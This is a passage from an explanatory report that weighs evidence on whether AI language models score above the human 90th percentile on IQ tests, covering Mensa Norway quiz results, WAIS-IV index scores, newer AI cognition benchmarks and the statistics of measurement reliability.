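| April 2026 | Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | – | 130 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, text and images | – | 136 |

By the end of 2024, the best model had scored above 119 on the public quiz by the smallest possible margin, but almost certainly not on the private test. By the end of 2025, the best models had scored above 119 on both.

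The evidence for the private test in 2025 is weaker than it looks in the table. The figure of 125 comes from *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (Jaš, 2025), a conference paper from the University of Ljubljana that analyses Tracking AI's data. The paper has faults. Its reference list gives two differently titled articles the same identifier, and its trend line doesn't reach an IQ of 100 on the public quiz until December 2024, three months after o1 scored 120.

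Even so, the score of 125 fits the scores before and after it. o3 scored 116 on the private test in April 2025, and a year later the highest private score was 130, according to Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026). A straight line between those two scores crosses the cut-off of 119 in July 2025 and reaches 122 by September. Progress would have had to pause unusually for the best models' private scores to stay below the cut-off until the end of the year.

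The December 2025 scores are far above the 90th-percentile cut-off. Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* (2025) reports 147 for GPT-5.2 Pro and 141 for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and Aigazine's *OpenAI GPT-5.2 Pro scores 147 on Mensa Norway AI intelligence ranking* lists Gemini 3 Pro as tied with GPT-5.2 Thinking. Lott had not expected models to pass 140 until 2026. But the quiz's own scale stops at 145, so Tracking AI must have used a different conversion to get 147.

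ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had reached 136 on the private test, which uses unpublished puzzles, by July 2026. It was the first model to score above 130 on that test. o3 had reached the same score as GPT-5.6 15 months earlier, but on the public puzzles. Claude Fable 5 scored 130 on the private test. Two other recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna Max and Claude Opus 4.8, scored between about 117 and 123, too close to the 90th percentile of 119 for a single published score to show whether they exceed it.

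The results above are for the best models. Most of the models tested scored below the 90th percentile. Jaš found that most of the systems on Tracking AI in September 2025 had IQs between 90 and 110. Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* (2026) reproduces results from April 2026, in which 8 of the 18 models that worked from text exceeded 119 on the public quiz. The other ten included Microsoft's Copilot, at 101, and Perplexity, at 97.

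The website AI IQ estimates a model's IQ from its results on AI benchmarks, according to VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here*. In May 2026 the site put GPT-5.5 near 136 and Claude Opus 4.7 at about 132. These figures look like Tracking AI's, but they don't come from an IQ test, so they can't show that a model exceeds the 90th percentile on one.

### Why public scores are higher

o3's private score was 20 points below its public one, a difference of about seven puzzles on the public quiz. Contamination is the obvious suspect. The *visual iq test* dataset contains the picture, the correct letter and a written explanation for every one of the 35 puzzles. A developer that collects text from the web could easily gather such a page. The model might then learn which letter goes with which puzzle, and it would need to remember only seven answers that it couldn't work out to account for the whole gap.

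Contamination can also be indirect. A model that has read 35 explanations has learned which rules puzzle writers often use, even if it remembers no answers. That would also help on Lott's private puzzles if they follow similar rules. Even on a private test, where it can't recall answers, the model is more familiar with matrix puzzles than most people are.

Jaš offers two observations in support of contamination. Older models did fairly well on the public quiz, while very recent models earned most of the top private scores. Public scores also rose faster than private ones. Both patterns would be expected if training data increasingly included the quiz, but also if the private test were harder, since older models would then fail on it first.

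Reports disagree about the difficulty of the private test. TechRadar's *AI took a huge leap in IQ* describes it as designed to match the public one, while CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* calls it harder. Settling this would require giving both tests to the same sample of people. If they also averaged 20 points lower on the private test, its difficulty would be enough to explain o3's gap.

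A few models did not score lower on the private test. According to Money.bg, Perplexity scored 97 on both tests in spring 2026, and a version of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher on the private test. If that test were much harder, all of these models should have scored lower on it. Chance may explain these exceptions, because a few lucky answers move a score by several points, but they are still evidence against difficulty being the whole explanation for the gap.

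Chance also widens the gap for whichever model is in the news. Journalists write about the model at the top of the public ranking, which often got there partly by luck. That luck doesn't carry over to a second test, so the model's score there tends to be lower. This effect is probably small when the score is an average of seven sittings, and it couldn't produce a 20-point gap alone.

The cause of the gap matters less for the 90th-percentile question when a private score is high. GPT-5.6's 136 exceeds the cut-off of 119 whether the private test is as hard as the public one or harder. A score slightly below 119, such as o3's 116, is more ambiguous. It corresponds to the 86th percentile if the two tests are equally hard, but if the private test is only four points harder, o3 was already above the 90th percentile in April 2025.

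Jaš also mentions that outsiders can't inspect private tests. This means they can't check whether a puzzle has two defensible answers or whether a description leaves something out. The puzzles may also not stay private. Each time a model takes a test, the puzzles go to its developer's servers, and a developer that trains on users' conversations could end up training on them.

### Words and images

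The norm group worked from pictures, so a model's score on images is the fairer comparison with people. Most models also score lower on images. The public scores below are from Ekonomim's April 2026 list and include every model with a score in both formats.

| Model | Words | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 141 | 132 |
| GPT-5.3 | 136 | 109 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 |
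| Claude Opus 4.6 | 130 | 82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 106 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |

Claude Opus 4.6 exceeds the 90th percentile on this quiz when the puzzles are described in words, scoring at about the 98th, but falls to about the 12th when they are shown as images. It got 12 answers right with images, one fewer than GPT-4 got in words two years earlier. The puzzles and their rules are the same in both formats, so the low score probably reflects a limitation in reading the pictures rather than in reasoning about the patterns.

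Only three of the eight models exceeded 119 in both formats: Grok-4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The gap between text and image scores used to be larger and more consistent. On Mr Branding's list in June 2025, o3 scored 133 with text and 86 with images, Claude Opus 4 scored 118 and 80, and Grok-3 Think scored 111 and 62. The top ten scores Voronoi reported that month all came from text tests. Cohen (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Belong in Mensa?*, describes an earlier University of Southern California study, separate from Tracking AI, that also found problems with images. It tested 24 models that can process images on visual puzzles in the style of Raven's, and the open-source models did badly.

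In December 2025, Analytics Vidhya listed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at 135 with images, 49 points above o3's score six months earlier. Before the later deadline, at least one model had therefore exceeded the 90th percentile in the format the norm group used, although only on the public quiz. By July 2026, the image and text versions of GPT-5.6 both scored 136 on the private quiz.

### The strange case of GPT-5.4 Pro

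GPT-5.4 Pro is the only model in the table that did far worse when the questions were given in words. It scored 73, which corresponds to about nine right answers and is close to the random-guessing baseline. In early April 2026, CryptoSlate had reported a score of 150 for GPT-5.4 Pro on the same quiz, without specifying the format.

Money.bg reports that the model with the highest score on the private test, 130, scored only 73 on the public quiz. The article calls it GPT-5.5 Pro, but elsewhere gives 73 as GPT-5.4 Pro's public score, so the name is probably a mistake for GPT-5.4 Pro. If so, that model did very well on puzzles it had never seen and barely better than chance on puzzles anyone can look up, whereas contamination would have raised its public score relative to its private one.

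A fault in the testing is a more likely explanation than a lack of ability. The model may have refused questions, run out of time before answering, or replied in a form that Tracking AI's software couldn't read. On Lott's extended scale, a sitting with no usable answers would score

85 − 3 × 13 = 46.

Three such sittings and one at 150 would average 72, one point below the published figure. Neither Ekonomim nor Money.bg explains the 73, so this is a guess. A rolling average can hide how much scores vary, since a 73 could come from a model that gets nine puzzles right every time or from one that usually returns nothing and occasionally solves them all.

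The two cases would matter differently to an employer or a forecaster. A model that often fails to return an answer is an unreliable product, even if it reasons well when it does answer.

### The quiz as a measure of people

Mensa Norway says the quiz gives an indication of general cognitive ability but can't replace a professional intelligence test. Mensa International offers the same quiz for practice, recommends a supervised test instead, and credits Olav Hoel Dørum with both the questions and the scoring. Lott did most of the work for the AI tests, including writing the descriptions and the private puzzles and extending the scale below its official minimum. A mistake in any of these could affect many models' scores at once.

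People have 25 minutes for the whole quiz, and some run out of time before the hardest puzzles, whereas a reasoning model can produce pages of intermediate text on a single puzzle. With unlimited time, people would presumably score higher on average, and a model would need more than 25 right answers to outscore 90% of them.

The earlier results are the most sensitive to errors of this kind. If the scale overstates models' scores by five points, o1's 120 becomes 115 and no longer exceeds the cut-off, so no model passes by the end of 2024 on either test. The best private score of September 2025 drops from 125 to 120 and only just passes. The public scores of 141 from December 2025 become 136 and pass easily. It would take an error of more than 20 points, roughly the gap between o3's public and private scores, to bring those below 119.

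## Scores on full intelligence test batteries

A full test battery covers vocabulary, general knowledge, memory, arithmetic, spatial ability and speed, as well as the one kind of reasoning that a matrix quiz tests. The most detailed battery results for language models come from the WAIS-IV, the 2008 edition of the Wechsler scale, which the WAIS-5 has since replaced. Most models tested on it in 2024 scored at or above the 98th percentile on its verbal and memory sections, but nearly all of those that could read images scored below the 1st percentile on its visual section.

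### What the WAIS-IV asks

The test has four indexes, each made up of several subtests. The ten core subtests count towards the scores by default, and the five marked with an asterisk are extras.

| Index | Subtest | What the taker does |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | Similarities | Explains how two things are alike, such as a kite and an aeroplane |
| | Vocabulary | Defines words |
| | Information | Answers general knowledge questions |
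| | Comprehension* | Answers questions about social situations and everyday problems |
| Perceptual reasoning | Block Design | Arranges blocks to copy a design |
| | Matrix Reasoning | Picks the image that completes a pattern |
| | Visual Puzzles | Picks the pieces that fit together to make a picture |
| | Figure Weights* | Picks the shapes that balance a scale |
| | Picture Completion* | Says what is missing from a picture |
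| Working memory | Digit Span | Repeats digits forwards, backwards and in numerical order |
| | Arithmetic | Solves word problems without pen and paper |
| | Letter-Number Sequencing* | Sorts a mixed string of letters and numbers |
| Processing speed | Symbol Search | Checks quickly whether a target symbol appears in a group |
| | Coding | Copies symbols from a key as fast as possible |
| | Cancellation* | Marks the shapes that fit a rule |

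The examiner scores each answer by the manual. In Roivainen's example from Scientific American, someone who defines a gadget as a thing like their phone gets one point, and someone who calls it a small device or tool for a specific task gets two. The examiner adds up the points and converts the total to a scaled score using a table for the taker's age group. Scaled scores have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, so the 90th percentile is at 10 + 3 × 1.28 = 13.8, and a taker needs a 14 to reach it.

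The examiner then adds the scaled scores within each index and converts the sum to a scale with a mean of 100. The Full Scale IQ comes from all ten core subtests. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), a study that gave people the Japanese version, points out that this IQ compares people with others of their age. A 70-year-old and a 25-year-old with the same IQ may have answered very different numbers of questions correctly.

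In 2023, Roivainen gave ChatGPT five subtests and estimated its verbal IQ at 155, higher than 99.9 percent of the 2,450 Americans in the norm group of the older WAIS-III. ChatGPT got full marks on Similarities and Information and solved every arithmetic problem. Verbal IQ and Full Scale IQ are highly correlated in people, so Roivainen concluded that ChatGPT appeared very intelligent by human standards. But when he asked for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children, ChatGPT missed the answer, Sebastian, and replied that it didn't know which Sebastian he meant.

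### Ten models from 2024

A year later, researchers also gave models the visual subtests, and verbal ability no longer predicted performance on the rest of the battery. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Most of the researchers worked at Google. Six of the models could process images and took the visual subtests, while the other four received only text.

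The researchers turned each question into a prompt and kept the manual's instructions and examples, with a few changes. They removed lines such as the one allowing the taker to hear a problem only once more, because models tended to output a request for the repeat instead of an answer. They left in words such as "Listen", and some models responded that they were text-based and couldn't hear. Two clinical psychologists trained on the WAIS-IV scored the answers and settled ambiguous cases together. Because a language model has no age, the researchers chose to compare the scores with those of people aged 25 to 29.

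No model could take Block Design, which requires hands. The manual allows Figure Weights as a substitute, so the researchers could still calculate the perceptual reasoning index. They skipped the processing speed subtests because they saw no way to follow the original procedure closely enough for the norms to apply. Coding, for instance, partly measures how fast a person can write. Without the processing speed index, they could not calculate a Full Scale IQ for any of the models.

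The table gives each index score, with its percentile in brackets. A dash means the model couldn't process images.

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 (99.9) | 145 (99.9) | 81 (10) |
| GPT-4o | 141 (99.7) | 150 (over 99.9) | 58 (0.3) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 (99.7) | 145 (99.9) | 52 (under 0.1) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 (99) | 150 (over 99.9) | 50 (under 0.1) |
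| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 (99) | 150 (over 99.9) | 50 (under 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 (82) | 139 (99.5) | 50 (under 0.1) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 143 (99.8) | 139 (99.5) | – |
| Gemini Advanced | 134 (99) | 150 (over 99.9) | – |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 132 (98) | 139 (99.5) | – |
| Gemini Nano | 89 (23) | 95 (37) | – |

Eight of the ten models exceeded the 90th percentile on verbal comprehension and nine on working memory. The two that fell short on verbal comprehension, Gemini Nano and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are small models that Google built to be cheap or to run on a phone. None of the six models that took the visual subtests exceeded the 90th percentile on perceptual reasoning.

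Learned knowledge raised the verbal scores. Every model, including Gemini Nano, scored at or above the 99.6th percentile on Information, the general knowledge subtest. On Similarities, which requires more reasoning, only five of the ten models reached the 90th percentile, and the best, GPT-4o, was at the 95th. Gemini Pro 1.0 was at the 25th percentile on Similarities, but its perfect scaled scores of 19 on Vocabulary and Information lifted its verbal index to the 98th percentile.

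The working memory scores are probably the most inflated. A person hears the digits once and has to remember them, whereas a model still has them in its prompt while it writes its answer. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that this gave the models an advantage. Still, the subtests weren't trivial for every model. The small Gemini Nano scored at the 99.6th percentile for repeating digits forwards but at the 2nd for reversing them, and it couldn't sort a single string of letters and numbers.

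On perceptual reasoning, several models got an index score of 50, the lowest possible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better than the others, scoring at the 50th percentile on Figure Weights and the 25th on Matrix Reasoning, but it was below the 1st on Visual Puzzles and Picture Completion. Its predecessor, Claude 3 Opus, had scored at or near the bottom on all four.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verbal index was 64 points above its perceptual index, and GPT-4o's was 83 points above. According to the study, only about 0.2 percent of people in the norm group had a comparable gap. A clinician who saw this profile in a patient would suspect a specific problem with vision or spatial processing and wouldn't rely on the overall score.

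All ten models came out before the end of 2024, so the results bear directly on the earlier deadline, but none of the ten is o1 or another reasoning model. There is no comparable evidence for the later deadline. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) also reports WAIS-IV scores, but for six of the same 2024 models. These appear to be the most recent WAIS index scores that clinicians have produced for language models.

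### How a composite score hides a failure

A model could exceed the 90th percentile overall while failing badly on one index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's three indexes average

(145 + 145 + 81) / 3 = 123.7,

which is above the cut-off of 119, although its perceptual reasoning was worse than that of about nine in ten people.

The publisher calculates a composite score by adding up scaled scores and looking up how rare the total is in the norm group, rather than by simply averaging them. People rarely do extremely well on several abilities at once, so a high total is rarer than the separate scores suggest. For example, the three core scaled scores in GPT-4o's verbal index were 15, 16 and 19, an average of 16.7, which is 2.22 standard deviations above the mean. Converting that average directly gives an IQ of 133, but the norm table gives 141.

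The same adjustment applies to an average of indexes. If each pair of indexes has a correlation of r among people, the average of three indexes has a standard deviation of

15 × √((1 + 2r) / 3).

With r at 0.6, the standard deviation of the average is 12.8 instead of 15. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average is 23.7 points above the mean, or 1.84 of these standard deviations, which gives an IQ of about 128. The table lists IQs adjusted this way for all six models that took the visual subtests. The adjusted figures are estimates, since the publisher has no norm table for this combination.

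| Model | Simple average | Adjusted composite | Lowest index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 124 | 128 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | 116 | 119 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 113 | 115 | 52 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 113 | 115 | 50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 112 | 114 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 101 | 101 | 50 |

GPT-4o's overall score is almost exactly at the 90th percentile, even though 997 people in 1,000 would score higher on perceptual reasoning. Whether it exceeds the 90th percentile depends on how its scores are averaged.

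The missing fourth index, processing speed, could also change the result. In a simple average of the four indexes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would need a speed score of 105 to reach 119. Its average would be 105 if the tester gave it the minimum speed score of 50 because it can't hold a pencil, and 130 if the tester let it answer electronically and gave it the maximum of 150. Both choices are defensible, so a Full Scale IQ for this model would depend mostly on how the tester scored speed.

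A forecaster could avoid these problems by requiring every index to exceed the cut-off. All six models fail under that rule, and no plausible choice of weights would make them pass.

### A harder battery without human norms

The WAIS-IV is poorly suited to tracking later models, because many models already scored at the top of its memory scale and the bottom of its visual one. For their 2026 paper, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues therefore built the AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quotient) Benchmark. It has 428 new items in nine subtests, most of them modelled on the WAIS-IV but with a higher ceiling. For example, the WAIS-IV's Digit Span stops at nine digits, while the new memory subtests go up to 1,600.

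Two of the subtests pose similar balance puzzles, one in words and one in images. In one of the harder verbal items, three hearts balance a rectangle and a triangle, two rectangles balance two squares and a heart, and three squares balance a heart and a triangle. The model has to pick what balances five rectangles. The three equations determine only the ratios of the four unknown weights. If a heart weighs 8, a rectangle must weigh 11, a triangle 13 and a square 7. Five rectangles then weigh 55, and the only matching option is two hearts and three triangles (2 × 8 + 3 × 13 = 55).

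The researchers tested six versions of Google's Gemini, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro. The table gives the percentage of items that 1.5 Flash (2024), 2.5 Pro (2025) and 3.1 Pro (2026) answered correctly.

| Subtest | Items | 1.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro | 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 184 | 96 | 98 | 99 |
| Balance puzzles in words | 39 | 46 | 90 | 97 |
| Recognising a string of digits | 18 | 67 | 100 | 100 |
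| Reversing digits | 18 | 39 | 89 | 100 |
| Putting digits in order | 18 | 61 | 100 | 100 |
| Putting letters and digits in order | 18 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Completing visual patterns | 45 | 29 | 62 | 80 |
| Balance puzzles in images | 39 | 31 | 69 | 97 |
| Spotting what is missing from a picture | 49 | 53 | 63 | 80 |

In a statistical model that adjusted for item difficulty, Gemini 2.5 Pro's odds of a correct answer were 10 times those of 1.5 Flash, and 3.1 Pro's were 52 times those of 1.5 Flash. If 1.5 Flash had a 50 percent chance of solving an item, 2.5 Pro would have a 91 percent chance and 3.1 Pro a 98 percent chance.

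Visual abilities lagged behind verbal ones, although by the last version the gap was smaller than the paper's conclusions imply. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 90 percent of the balance puzzles in words but only 69 percent of those in images, and Galatzer-Levy and colleagues cite gaps like this as evidence of an architectural bias towards language. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97 percent in both formats. The first three versions all found the missing part in 53 to 55 percent of the pictures, which fits the abstract's description of visual-perceptual organisation as largely stagnant, but 3.1 Pro found it in 80 percent. Pattern completion did level off at the end, with 38 of 45 items correct for Gemini 3.0 Flash and 36 for 3.1 Pro, a difference small enough to be chance.

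The study's OpenAI models ranged from o1-mini and o1 to GPT-5.4, and their visual reasoning improved in a similarly uneven way. Two of the smaller models, o1-mini and o3-mini, couldn't take the visual subtests.

None of these scores can be converted to a percentile, because the benchmark uses Gemini 1.5 Flash as its reference point and has no human norm group. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 80 percent on visual patterns would be at the 95th percentile if people averaged 60 percent with a standard deviation of 12, but at the 16th if they averaged 85 percent with a standard deviation of 5. The benchmark shows that the weakness of the 2024 models shrank quickly, so their WAIS scores are a poor guide to models from late 2025, but it can't show where those later models would rank among people.

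### Ten abilities and a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* evaluates a model from 2025 on a wider range of abilities than the WAIS covers. A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety based the evaluation on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major IQ tests follow. The theory arranges human abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. The researchers chose ten broad domains, gave each a maximum of 10 percentage points, and divided those points among narrower tasks. A system that gets all 100 points counts as AGI.

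| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 5 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 58 |

GPT-5's total sometimes appears as 57 because one table in *A Definition of AGI* lists 4 points for working memory instead of 5. The paper's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, so models from late 2025 have no official score.

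GPT-5's total of 58 percent is the share of points it earned against the standard of a well-educated adult. It is not an IQ or a percentile, because no sample of people took the tests to show how scores are distributed. The standard is easier to meet than the 90th percentile in that a system only has to match such an adult, but harder in that it has to do so in every domain, including hearing. The researchers also describe a system with a perfect score as highly proficient across all the domains, which many people with degrees would not be.

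The names of cognitive domains can be misleading too. GPT-4 Turbo got the highest possible score on the WAIS-IV working memory index, but GPT-4 earned only 2 of 10 points for working memory here. It got full marks for text and nothing for sounds, images and video, which the WAIS-IV index doesn't cover. GPT-4 also got zero for on-the-spot reasoning, even though OpenAI had placed it at the 88th percentile on the LSAT.

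GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories is the most serious weakness in the table. The tasks include remembering the ending of a story the user shared the day before, or a new format agreed on earlier in the week. A model's training ends before people use it, so it can't retain what it learns from a conversation as a person does. The zero matters for a claim about general intelligence, but it wouldn't lower a WAIS score because the WAIS-IV doesn't test this kind of memory.

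*A Definition of AGI* warns that its total can hide such a failure, and that a system with 90 percent overall but no long-term memory would still have a form of amnesia. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a way to penalise uneven profiles. With n domain scores from s₁ to sₙ, he calculates a generalised mean,

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, the weakest scores count for more. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, and for very large negative values it approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58 to 24 percent and GPT-4's from 27 to 7 percent.

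The exact figures depend on how the formula handles zeros. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth and reports a geometric mean of 16 percent for GPT-5. Replacing the zero with 1 percent would give 39 percent. His general point holds, because GPT-5 is very uneven, but 24 percent isn't a more exact measure of its ability than 58 percent. The formula also doesn't transfer well to the WAIS, because an IQ scale has no true zero and multiplying IQs is meaningless. The closest equivalent on the WAIS is the lowest index score.

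### Evidence on the weak abilities in 2025

Some tests compare GPT-5 with people on the abilities where the 2024 models were weakest. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports results for part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning. GPT-4o scored 44 percent and GPT-5 scored 71 percent, while people averaged 89 percent. On MindCube, which tests memory for how a space is laid out, GPT-4o scored 39 percent and GPT-5 scored 60 percent, also below the human average. The SPACE figure for GPT-5 comes from internal tests at the Center for AI Safety. Khoja also helped write *A Definition of AGI*.

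In August 2025, GPT-5 had closed more than half of GPT-4o's gap with people on SPACE but still scored below the average person. That is almost certainly below the 90th percentile, so GPT-5 would probably have failed a rule that required a model to pass on every ability. The SPACE tests are not WAIS subtests, however, and by December a later model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had far exceeded the 90th percentile on Mensa Norway's picture puzzles. The best models may therefore have passed some visual subtests and failed others.

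The evidence on adapting to new rules is mixed. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, test-takers sort cards by a hidden rule, are told only whether each choice was right, and must notice when the rule changes. *A Definition of AGI* uses this test as its example of adaptation and gives GPT-5 no points for that ability. But in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), GPT-5 worked out six successive rules in every run of an easy version and almost never kept following an old one. Gemini 3 Pro did equally well, while Grok 4.1 Fast averaged only one completed rule. GPT-5's results may differ between the papers because of how the researchers presented the cards or how long the model reasoned. *A Definition of AGI* tested it in "Auto" mode, in which ChatGPT adjusts how much it reasons to suit each question.

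Later models adapt better still. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn what to do in unfamiliar puzzle environments. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with a special adapter and used about half as many actions per level as human solvers. It scored 62.7 percent with the test's standard software. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, eight months after the later deadline, so the result is only weak evidence of how the models of 2025 would have ranked.

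## What reliable performance requires

A single score above the 90th percentile could be luck, so "reliably" has to mean more than that. It has at least four possible meanings: the score is so far above the cut-off that measurement error is an unlikely explanation, the model passes every time it takes the same test, it still passes when the questions are reworded, or the result holds across many tests and many models. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of research that gives psychological tests to language models, describes reliable results as stable across time, contexts and raters, which is compatible with several of these meanings.

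### A score clear of measurement error

People who take two equivalent versions of a test rarely get the same score on both. They might guess well on one and misread a question on the other. The correlation between the two sets of scores is the test's reliability coefficient, r. It is close to 1 if people keep almost the same standing on both versions and 0 if the scores are pure luck. The standard error of measurement (SEM) turns r into points:

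SEM = SD × √(1 − r).

The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between a person's score and the average they would get over many equivalent tests. The IQ scale has a standard deviation (SD) of 15, so a test with a reliability of r = 0.90 has a standard error of 15 × √0.10 = 4.7 points.

If measurement errors follow a bell curve, luck raises a score by more than 1.645 standard errors only 5 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident (one-sided) that someone's long-run average exceeds the cut-off of 119.2, we need a score about 8 points above it (1.645 × 4.7), or about 127. This margin depends heavily on the test's reliability, r.

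| Reliability coefficient | Standard error | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6.7 | 130.3 |
| 0.90 | 4.7 | 127.0 |
| 0.95 | 3.4 | 124.7 |
| 0.97 | 2.6 | 123.5 |

OpenAI's o1 scored 120 on Mensa Norway's public quiz in 2024. If the quiz has a reliability of 0.90, someone whose long-run average was exactly at the 90th percentile would score 120 or higher about 43 percent of the time. The same person would reach the best private score of September 2025, about 125, roughly 11 percent of the time, and would almost never reach the public scores of 141 from December 2025.

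Tracking AI publishes averages, which vary less by chance than single scores. If sittings were independent, averaging seven of them, as for o3's score of 136, would divide the standard error by √7, to 1.8 points, and lower the threshold to about 122. But every sitting uses the same 35 puzzles, so averaging doesn't remove any advantage a model gets from puzzles that happen to suit it. The right threshold for a seven-sitting average is therefore between 122 and 127.

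A standard error estimated on people may not apply to a language model. The coefficient r depends on how much the people in the sample differ from one another. If a group of graduates with a standard deviation of 10 took the same test, with the same error of 4.7 points, r would fall from 0.90 to 0.78. Nobody has defined a population of language models from which to calculate an equivalent figure.

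Luck also has different causes in people and models. A person may get tired or lose concentration. Ye and colleagues explain that a model usually picks each word at random from a range of likely ones, and that a tester can reduce this randomness or turn it off. With it off, the model should give the same answers every time, so its scores would look perfectly repeatable, but a small change to the instructions could still change them. Ye and colleagues warn that this sensitivity to prompts and settings makes it harder to assume that a test measures a stable trait.

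Psychologists sometimes apply a further correction that makes even less sense for a model. High scores are partly due to good luck, so the best estimate of a person's long-run average is closer to 100 than the score is. With r at 0.90, a score of 127 gives an estimate of 100 + 0.9 × 27 = 124.3, and the score needed for 95 percent confidence rises to about 130. The correction works because very high ability is rare among people. A model doesn't come from that population, so there is no reason to pull its score towards the human average.

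### The same result at every sitting

Suppose a model scores above the 90th percentile on a test in 90 percent of sittings, and each sitting is independent. Over five sittings, it has a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of doing so every time and a 99.999 percent chance (1 − 0.1⁵) of doing so at least once. A report that the model "can" exceed the 90th percentile and a report that it "always" does could therefore describe the same model.

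On a test with 35 questions and a pass mark of 25, like Mensa Norway's quiz with a cut-off at the 90th percentile, a model with a 75 percent chance on each question averages 26.25 right answers. Adding up the chances of every score from 25 to 35 gives

P(pass) = Σ C(35, i) × 0.75ⁱ × 0.25³⁵⁻ⁱ = 0.76,

where C(35, i) is the number of ways to choose which i questions the model gets right. So a model whose average is above the pass mark still fails about one sitting in four. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of ability.

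| Chance on each question | Passes one sitting | Passes at least one of five | Passes all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 51% | 97% | 3% |
| 75% | 76% | 99.9% | 25% |
| 80% | 93% | over 99.9% | 68% |
| 85% | 99% | over 99.9% | 95% |

As accuracy rises from 70 to 85 percent, the chance of passing at least one of five attempts barely changes, while the chance of passing all five rises from almost zero to near certainty.

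The calculation assumes that every question is equally hard for the model. At the other extreme, a model that always solves only the same 26 of the 35 puzzles passes every sitting with 74 percent accuracy, while one that always solves only the same 24 never passes. An average score doesn't distinguish these models from one whose right answers vary from sitting to sitting.

AI researchers write "pass@k" for at least one success in k tries and "pass^k" for success in all k. *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual test of factual knowledge, uses the same idea under the names best-of-N and worst-of-N, with up to 32 answers per question. As the number of answers grows, the best-of-N score can only rise and the worst-of-N score can only fall. A wide gap between them means the model often gives both right and wrong answers to the same question.

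Five passes in five sittings are limited evidence of reliability, because a model that passes only 55 percent of the time would pass all five about one time in 20. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model passes at least 90 percent of the time, a tester would need 29 passes in a row.

### How much real models vary

In *CIVI* (2026), a test of AI search agents on civic information, models answered the same 410 questions three times. On average, a model's best run was 2.2 percentage points above its worst, and only two models swapped places in the ranking. If each answer had independently had a 70 percent chance of being right, the gap would typically have been about 3.8 points. The actual gap was smaller, so there must have been many questions that a model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong.

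That is more reassuring for a long test than for a short one, because chance matters more when there are fewer questions. On a 35-question quiz, the same amount of inconsistency would produce a gap of about two and a half questions, or seven to eight IQ points, between the best and worst of three sittings. This estimate is rough because it applies results from civic questions to matrix puzzles, but it suggests that a model averaging 120 would often fall below the cut-off, while one averaging 141 almost never would.

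Reasoning makes some answers much more consistent. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes an experiment in which six models attempted five letter-counting questions, for a total of 3,000 answers at each of two settings. Accuracy was 80.3 percent without reasoning and 99.3 percent with a lot of reasoning. Two Claude models each got all 500 answers right at both settings. The other four models averaged about 70 percent without reasoning and 99 percent with it. Letter counting is a narrow task, but the experiment shows that a setting the tester chooses can determine whether a model is erratic or almost perfectly consistent.

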